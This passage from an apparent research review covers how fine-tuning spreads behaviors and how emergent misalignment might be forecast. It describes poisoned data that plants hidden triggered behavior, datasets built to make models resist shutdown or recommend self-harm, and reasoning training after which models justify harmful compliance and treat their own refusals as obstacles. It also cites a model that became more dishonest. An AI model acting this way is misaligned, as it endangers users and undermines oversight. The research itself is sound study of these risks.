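Reasoning traces, the written steps before an answer, also seemed to reduce misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt after training on Qwen's ordinary answers. The rate was 3.1% when Qwen had reasoned first and the training data included its reasoning. It was 6.3% when the researchers deleted that reasoning and left only empty reasoning markers, so most of the improvement can't come from what the traces contained. The test also switched reasoning off. For models trained on full traces, this difference from training might alone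 have made the misalignment less visible.

Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which is probably on-policy and includes reasoning, is a more favorable case. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced misalignment there by 75–90%, but they tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so this figure doesn't show what the prompt would trigger.

### When clean data strengthens a condition

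Contrast with clean data can even bring out a behavior that harmful data alone would not have taught. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned datasets that had little effect by themselves but created a hidden, triggered behavior when mixed with clean data. The effect was generally strongest when the clean data resembled the poisoned data. It also occurred in a small image classifier, so it isn't specific to language models.

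They explain this with a regression on two features, the task and a cue that appears only in the poisoned examples. Without clean data, the task and the cue always occur together. The model then links the behavior mostly to the task, because this takes a smaller change, so the behavior doesn't appear in conversations about other things. Clean examples contain the task without the behavior, which leaves the cue as the better predictor. Contrast can usefully confine a behavior through the same process, but here it ties the behavior to a condition that nobody wanted. The explanation is partial, since it doesn't account for cases in which enough poisoned data worked without any clean data.

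Developers therefore can't show that a dataset is harmless by training on it alone. They also need to test the final mixture, especially when it combines sources with distinctive styles, as Tülu 3's "chunky" post-training data did.

### Varied instructions

Experiments on capabilities can test varied surface forms more cleanly, because each answer is simply right or wrong. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training puzzles had one box on a 6-by-6 grid, and the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the varied version, each example replaced these with four random words and explained what they meant. These are the success rates for a Qwen model:

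| Training | Training puzzles | Renamed commands | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Answers, varied commands | 91% | 84–92% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| Written reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 97–100% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

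The model trained only on answers had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training, so it failed completely when the prompt renamed the commands. It solved 93% of the puzzles when the old commands still worked despite the new instructions.

Varying the commands solved this problem but did not help with harder puzzles. Written reasoning helped with the second box, and combining the two gave the best result on every test. The researchers picked each model's best checkpoint using these same tests, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. But choosing a checkpoint can't easily explain a jump from 0% to about 90%.

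The benefit is smaller when the test changes both the wording and the task. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on 48 datasets, using either one prompt template or several for each dataset, and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. They scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 1. On the worst wording, the smallest Llama model scored 0.210 when trained with one template and 0.363 with several. Training for longer on a single template did not match the gains from several, so extra training steps alone don't explain those gains.

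In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, several of the multi-template methods lowered the worst-case score. The gap between the best and worst wordings also remained at 40–57% of performance under every method. *RoboFollow* (2026) found similarly uneven results for robot control. Increasing the number of instruction wordings from one to five raised scores on two of three harder test levels, from 72.8% to 79.0% and from 41.5% to 53.0%. On the other, the score rose from 31.6% to 37.8% with three wordings, then fell to 32.0% with five.

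### More tasks with the same amount of training

It is harder to say how many tasks a model needs before it transfers to new ones. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers from scratch on 1 to 16 tasks with whole numbers, always for 20,000 steps. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 examples of a new task, subtracting one:

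| Tasks in the first stage | Accuracy at subtracting one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 72.2% |
| 8, with "add one" removed | 16.6% |
| 16 | 21.0% |
| 16, with twice as many steps | 36.1% |

Transfer seems to begin at eight tasks, mainly because the set of eight includes a closely related task, adding one, that the set of four doesn't. Removing that task eliminated most of the gain, so the number of tasks mattered less. The eight-task model also did poorly on other new tasks, scoring 8.2% on modular addition and 0% on sorting. These figures varied by 10 points or more between training runs, but that variation is too small to explain the largest differences.

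In most such experiments, the total amount of training stays fixed, so adding tasks leaves less training for each one. This partly explains the lower accuracy with 16 tasks. Doubling the number of steps restored the training per task but recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Research on in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, also has difficulty separating the effect of task variety from the effect of having less data per task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that training on more tasks consistently moves transformers from memorizing toward generalizing. But *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a setting in which this kind of shift depended on the amount of data per task. When each of the less common tasks kept the same share of the data, the model went on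 retrieving tasks it already knew, even with 256 of them. Having less data for each task may prevent memorization, apart from any effect of variety.

The range of the tasks can matter as much as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task is a direction, represented as a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks came from around the opposite pole. Models began to solve the test tasks only when the cap extended about 120° from its center, which on an ordinary sphere is three-quarters of the surface. This is one of the clearest thresholds in the literature, but nobody knows how to measure the equivalent angle between real tasks such as giving medical and financial advice.

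More variety can also be harmful. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied how many sentence templates each fact appeared in and found that an intermediate number worked best when training time was limited. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), models learned about new cities through several tasks. Including tasks that generalized poorly on their own made the models worse at using the new cities elsewhere.

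Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, found no advantage from mixing kinds of reasoning. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on artificial problems in deduction (applying rules), induction (finding a pattern) or abduction (finding the likeliest explanation), then tested them on realistic questions in ordinary language. The best average scores for each kind of training were:

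| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 70.1% | 58.7% |
| Induction | 69.5% | 57.6% |
| Abduction | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| All three | 69.0% | 56.1% |

The differences are small, but the order is the same in both models. The amount of data doesn't explain the order, because deduction had the fewest examples and the mixture had the most. Deduction also transferred best to the other artificial problems. The kind of reasoning a model was trained on therefore mattered more than the number of kinds, although the mixture did well on problems of the three kinds it contained.

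### Supervised and reinforcement training

Chu and colleagues (2025) popularized the claim that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorizes while reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes. The Sokoban results suggest that part of this difference comes from the data. Lin and colleagues reproduced SFT's failure to generalize when they used fixed instructions, but SFT matched or beat RL on most tests once they varied the instructions and added reasoning.

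Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that training length matters as well. They fine-tuned base models on mathematics problems with correct, detailed reasoning by Qwen3-32B. Performance on programming and science often fell at first, then recovered and exceeded the original level. An experiment that stopped early could therefore wrongly conclude that the training does not generalize. These are results for Qwen3-14B, where every trained model received 640 training steps:

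| Training data | Contest mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| 20,000 examples, seen once | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 examples, seen eight times | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 examples, seen eight times | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same 20,000 without the detailed reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| 20,000 examples of one number game, with reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

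The models in the second and third rows processed the same total number of examples, yet the one trained on an eighth as many different problems transferred better. Detailed reasoning is hard to learn, and seeing more problems once each didn't make up for learning each one less well. More variety did help when the model saw every example eight times, but that run also used batches eight times as large.

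The number game is even stronger evidence against simply counting subjects. Players combine given numbers to reach a target, which takes trial and error but little knowledge. On all three tests in the table, training on this one game with detailed reasoning beat training on varied mathematics problems without such reasoning. The models apparently learned procedures useful in other subjects, such as checking a step and going back. This required a capable model, since a 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse after the mathematics training.

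The same procedures may also weaken safety. After training with detailed reasoning, models complied with harmful requests more often, and 67.3% of the 14B model's responses contained justifications such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to persist until it got past an obstacle, and treated its own refusal as another.

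In a direct comparison with the same questions and number of updates, SFT beat a common RL method on all five reasoning tests. But the two methods used different amounts of computation, and the SFT data came from a stronger model, while an RL model learns from its own attempts. The reasoning in the Sokoban data also came from a model already trained with RL on the same game. These results show that SFT can generalize as well as RL when given good demonstrations, but not that the two methods are equivalent.

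*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), however, found that RL consistently beat SFT in legal translation, and it cites similar findings in document classification and medicine. The choice between RL and SFT therefore only weakly predicts how broadly a behavior will generalize, unless the source and variety of the data are also known.

### Which diversity predicts which transfer

How well a model transfers depends mostly on which properties varied in training and how they relate to the test. Varying the commands in Sokoban made the model robust to new commands but not to larger grids. Training on varied tasks helps most when one of them requires the same ability as the new task. *TRON* (2026) supports this for visual reasoning, where RL on one group of tasks transferred more to tasks that needed the same ability than to those with the same visual format.

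Training on varied data is also more likely to help a model transfer a general relation than an exact quantity. *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (Podstawski, 2026) fine-tuned three small models to estimate properties of networks, such as how densely connected they are. Each model was trained on two families of randomly generated networks and tested on a third. The models ranked the new networks well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, but their estimates explained only 47–80% of the variation in the true values.

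Those figures are for text that listed each point's neighbors together. When the text listed the same connections one by one, the estimates explained only 6–56% of the variation, while the rank correlations stayed at 0.86 or above. The format therefore affected how well exact values transferred much more than how well the ranking did. Podstawski did not train any models on only one family, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the second family helped.

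If the training data contains contrasting examples, we can predict that a behavior will become conditional, but the condition is harder to predict. The harmful recipes led to a condition based on the sea, while one inoculation prompt led to a condition that the opposite prompt could also satisfy. Persona-preserving regularization supplies contrast through a penalty, and the behavior also remains under the training prompt. Testers who know the training data should therefore build prompts from whatever distinguished the harmful examples from the rest, including their layout and wording. Without access to the data, they would have had little reason to include a fishing trip or a Python string in their prompts.

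## How well breadth can be forecast before training

Even a correct explanation of a behavior's spread may not help anyone forecast the next case. Betley, Cocola and colleagues can explain why training on old bird names gave a model a 19th-century persona, but if the model had started to talk like a naturalist instead, a similar argument would have explained it. A forecaster has to choose between such outcomes before training, and may be wrong.

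### What experts expected

Before publishing their results on insecure code, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers who had not seen them. Soligo and colleagues describe the survey as pre-registered. The respondents rated how surprising they would find each result in a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, one of Betley's colleagues, as saying that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility toward humans.

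This survey is better evidence than the claims of the many people who said after publication that they had expected the result. But rating surprise is not quite the same as forecasting, because someone who finds every unusual result surprising would give the same ratings as someone with a mistaken theory. We would need to know whether the real results surprised people more than the invented ones did, and Evans's summary doesn't include that comparison or the number of respondents. In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls it "a little survey" and says he knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect.

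*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) later scored people's predictions directly. It produced 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Ye and colleagues used search methods to generate candidate datasets and tested them by fine-tuning a small Qwen model. They kept datasets that caused the behavior, looked natural and had effects that language models found hard to detect.

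The researchers then showed people 64 datasets that ranged from predictable to surprising. Machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behavior that the data caused 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, so the data contained clues that people missed. Larger language models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The 63% and 86% figures depend on how many hard datasets were in the set. The task is also easier than a developer's, because a developer has to think of the unexpected behavior. Ye and colleagues cite a real case in which a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

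### Training examples in the prompt

The experiment that takes the least compute requires no training. A researcher puts a random sample of the training examples in the prompt, adds a question on another subject, and sees how the original model answers. This is in-context learning, and it often approximates fine-tuning well when the new question is of the same kind as the examples.

A model's behavior with the training data in its prompt is a poor guide to how fine-tuning on that data will affect its behavior on other subjects. In the reported tests, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data caused emergent misalignment, but putting such data in the prompt did not. The method also missed some cases of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't mention it. For example, a model can acquire a fondness for owls from lists of numbers.

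This is probably because a prompt only gives the model information about the current conversation. The model can treat several bad answers about careers as a pattern for career questions, or as someone else's mistakes, and its safety training still applies in full when the next question is about investments. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses in every conversation. It also uses thousands of examples, far more than such a prompt usually holds, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

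In tests by Wen and colleagues, a model could usually identify Hitler from harmless facts in its prompt, but recognizing a person is different from adopting that person's views. Eight evil examples in a prompt can make a model harmful, but Li and colleagues found that the harm appeared on different questions than it did after fine-tuning.

### Training a model to predict its own generalization

Researchers have tried to improve this method by training the model on the results of real fine-tuning runs. They prepared 100 datasets of slightly harmful advice, each about a different area such as careers, education or finance, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. One step of the further training went as follows:

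1. Choose two areas, such as careers and finance.
2. Put some of the bad career advice in the original model's prompt and ask it a question about finance.
3. Find out how the copy that was fine-tuned on career advice answered the same question.
4. Train the original model to give that answer.

The original model should gradually learn to respond to examples in a prompt as if it had trained on them. The researchers used the 2,500 pairs within the first 50 of the 100 areas for training and the other 7,500 pairs, each with at least one new area, for testing. A judge scored the predicted and actual answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated the typical difference between the two scores.

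The method worked for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which made smaller errors than the same model without the extra training. Its errors were also smaller than those of two baselines that used real outcomes but ignored either the area of the training data or the area of the question.

For a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, the forecasts did worse than both of these baselines. This failure is not very informative, because the model gave almost the same answers whichever kind of bad advice it had learned. That left little variation to forecast, and the baseline that ignored the training data was almost perfect.

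A more important limitation is that none of the test cases would surprise a person. Anyone who has seen bad career advice spread to finance and education would expect it to spread to another area. The researchers therefore tried datasets of everyday preferences and beliefs. For example, a model trained to say it dreams of being an artist also became more likely to say it handles stress through creative activities. A 14-billion-parameter model predicted such links fairly well, but people could probably guess them too.

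The researchers also tried to reproduce surprising cases, including the ones found by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, but could not do so in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method is therefore untested on the cases where it would be most useful. One published example isn't encouraging. After fine-tuning on old German place names such as Danzig, a small model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor, whereas the method had forecast Belgium and Montenegro.

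### Reading the dataset

Another approach is to have a language model inspect the training data and estimate the risk. To test this, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make one kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, clearly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. For the final test, the researchers held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so both the model and the data were new to the forecaster.

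They scored forecasts by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random case where the failure appeared gets a higher forecast than a random case where it didn't. Leading language models that read 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. Models asked to forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning did worse than guessing. The best method scored 0.80:

1. One language model searches the whole dataset and reports any harmful patterns.
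2. A language model uses the report to score how coherently the data push toward each kind of failure.
3. A logistic regression combines four numbers: the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often this failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, and how often the target model showed it before training.

The regression relies almost entirely on the highest score for any failure. If a dataset strongly teaches deception, the forecast for other failures also rises, which is consistent with the persona account. The highest score correlated at 0.79 with the number of different failures that appeared after training, and is one of the most direct forecasts of breadth available.

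Its practical value is still modest. Failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always predicted 22% would have an average squared error of about 0.17. The best method's error was 0.134, roughly a fifth lower. Most of the datasets contained examples of bad behavior, either written for the purpose or added to ordinary data. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a forecaster can recognize flawed data and judge how far the flaw will spread, and it includes no case like the bird names.

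The measurements came from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect behavior in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used their method to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chats, models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer misaligned options. But in open-ended conversations, they behaved little better than models trained on all the data.

### The sparse-autoencoder score

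Examples in a prompt can also be used to forecast which of a model's internal features fine-tuning will change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation *z* as a much longer list of numbers *h*, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

h = TopK(Wₑz − b)

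ẑ = W_d h + b

TopK keeps the *K* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices Wₑ and W_d and the vector *b* to make ẑ as close as possible to *z*. Since only a few numbers can be nonzero at once, each tends to represent a single recognizable concept, such as a type of mathematical definition.

The researchers calculate their score without fine-tuning the model:

1. Run the model on questions from the fine-tuning dataset, with and without two worked solutions from that dataset in the prompt. Select the 100 features that change most.
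2. Run the model on questions from another subject, with and without five worked solutions from that subject.
3. Add up the squared changes in the 100 selected features and average the total over the questions.

A high score means that fine-tuning should have a large effect on the other subject.

The first step works fairly well. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 selected features were among the 100 that changed most. If there were 16,000 features to choose from, two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one on average. A prompt can therefore reveal a good deal about what fine-tuning will change inside a model, even when the prompt doesn't reproduce the resulting behavior.

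They then compared the score with changes in accuracy on different subjects in the MMLU-Pro exam. The correlation was above 0.7 in all three models they tested. It was 0.77 when they trained Qwen on code instead of mathematics, and 0.71 for health conversations.

These correlations probably overstate how well the score works. The mathematics experiments included only those of the 14 subjects where accuracy had changed most or least. Leaving out the middle of the range makes a correlation look stronger, and a forecaster wouldn't know before training which subjects to leave out. With so few subjects left, the correlations could also be partly due to chance.

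The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction. After the mathematics training, accuracy fell on nearly every subject, and in two of the three models it fell even on mathematics. In Qwen, accuracy fell by 9.8% on engineering and by 0.2% on law. The score therefore indicates where fine-tuning will do the most damage, which is different from forecasting where a newly learned behavior will appear.

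The method also worked poorly for reinforcement learning, because the worked solutions in the prompt were a worse guide to which features would change. The correlation became strong when Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the features that had actually changed, but finding those features requires training the model first.

### How much of the outcome is predictable

Even an ideal forecaster would make some errors, because fine-tuning is partly random. For example, the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA vary between runs. Dubiński and colleagues found that copies of a model trained on the same data differed widely in how readily they adopted the Hitler persona, so we can't predict from the dataset alone which copies will adopt it.

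Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the forecasting error into two parts. Suppose that a forecaster has watched the first *c* steps of training and makes the best possible forecast of the final result. The expected squared error is:

error(c) = E(full) + V(c)

E(full) is the error that would remain after watching the whole training run, and V(c) is the extra error from having seen only part of it. Watching more steps can reduce only V(c). Under the researchers' assumptions, V(c) eventually falls no faster than:

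K × c^(−α)

*K* and α are positive constants that depend on the task. If V(c) follows this curve, watching ten times as many steps removes 90% of the extra error when α is 1, but only about half when α is 0.3.

Luo and colleagues use these quantities to explain why some tasks are easier to forecast than others. The result of training on sentiment classification is mostly predictable from the start, so a trial run adds little. Arithmetic problems need a longer trial, because the informative part of training comes late. With very noisy labels, even a long trial doesn't help much.

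Their experiments included 1,500 fine-tuning runs for each trial length, but they measured how much results varied between runs, which is only a proxy for a forecaster's error. The meaning of E(full) also depends on what the forecaster can observe. Someone who could see the final weights would know exactly which model training had produced, so the only remaining error would come from noise in the test.

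The framework covers a single performance score, not breadth. Extending it to breadth would require fine-tuning many copies of a model on the same data and measuring how much their out-of-domain rates vary. If copies trained on one dataset differ as much as copies trained on different datasets, no method that uses only the data can forecast breadth well. *TuneAhead* (2026) also forecasts performance, using dataset statistics and short trial runs, and warns that its forecasts should not be used as a safety filter.

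### Comparing the predictors

In this table, "before training" means before anyone has fine-tuned a model on the dataset in question.

| Predictor | What it needs | Before training? | What it forecasts | Where tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit line (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Results from other models trained on the same data, and the new model's in-domain rate | No | Rate on another subject | 5 models, 18 pairs of subjects | Median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice, 0.94 for sycophancy |
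| Activation distance (Li and colleagues) | Training prompts and test prompts | Yes, if the layer is fixed in advance | Which prompts get more harmful answers | 12 combinations of model and dataset | Rank correlation of −0.73 for grouped prompts |
| Persona distance (Zhao and colleagues) | System prompts | Yes | Narrowness across system prompts | 2 models, 4 behaviors, 15 prompts | Correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 |
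| Value directions (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues) | Sample replies for and against each value | Yes | Effect of training one value on the others | 4 models, 66 values | Rank correlation of 0.45 |
| Gradient match (Reddy and colleagues) | Training examples and sample harmful answers | Yes | Which examples cause misalignment | Insecure and secure code, 2 models | 55% and 43%, where chance is 50% |
| Self-prediction | Results of fine-tuning on other datasets | Yes | Harmfulness of answers in another area | 100 areas of advice | Beat its baselines at 4 billion parameters but not at 0.5 billion |
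| Reading the data, plus a regression (Chen and colleagues) | The dataset, results of earlier runs, and the model's failure rates before training | Yes | Whether a kind of failure becomes more common | 5 new models with new datasets | AUROC of 0.80 |
| Reading the data (Ye and colleagues) | Examples from the dataset | Yes | Which behavior the data cause | 64 datasets | 86% for a language model, 63% for people, where chance is 50% |
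| Sparse-autoencoder score (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Worked examples from both subjects | Yes | Size of the change in accuracy | 3 models, selected exam subjects | Correlations above 0.7 |

Only Ye and colleagues' method, which is to read the data, needs no access to the model or its outputs. Soligo and colleagues' efficiency and stability measures are omitted because they require training both a narrow and a general model first.

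The scores can't be ranked from best to worst. Activation distance seems to predict better than value directions, but its correlation is for averages over groups of prompts, while the one for value directions is for individual pairs of values. The probit line has some of the highest scores, but it also uses the most information, including the new model's in-domain rate after training. The two methods that read the data were also tested on different tasks, since one had to predict whether any failure would appear and the other only had to identify the behavior in datasets chosen because they cause one.

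In a fair comparison, every method would use the same information to forecast how much a behavior will increase on new subjects, languages, formats and system prompts, for each combination of model, dataset and behavior. The organizers would hold out whole behaviors as well as models and datasets, because a new behavior has no past frequency to forecast from. Chen and colleagues' regression could use each failure's past frequency because they used the same 16 kinds of failure throughout. The organizers would also hold out axes of transfer, to find out whether a method developed to forecast transfer to new subjects also works for new languages.

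The datasets from Ye and colleagues would work well as only part of such a test. Each one causes its target behavior, so a forecaster who predicted side effects everywhere would never raise a false alarm. The selection also favored datasets whose effects language models had failed to recognize, which puts language-model forecasters at a disadvantage. Adding ordinary datasets, chosen without regard to their effects, would reduce both problems.

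Each combination would need several training runs, all starting from the same checkpoint, since Wen and colleagues found that the effect of insecure code varies between checkpoints of the same model. The organizers would measure how well one run predicts another, which would show the best score any forecaster could hope for. They would leave out runs in which the model had barely learned the behavior, and would compare every method with simple guesses, such as the average rate on the test prompts after training on other datasets. Forecasters would have to submit their predictions, along with settings such as the layer or distance measure, before any training began.
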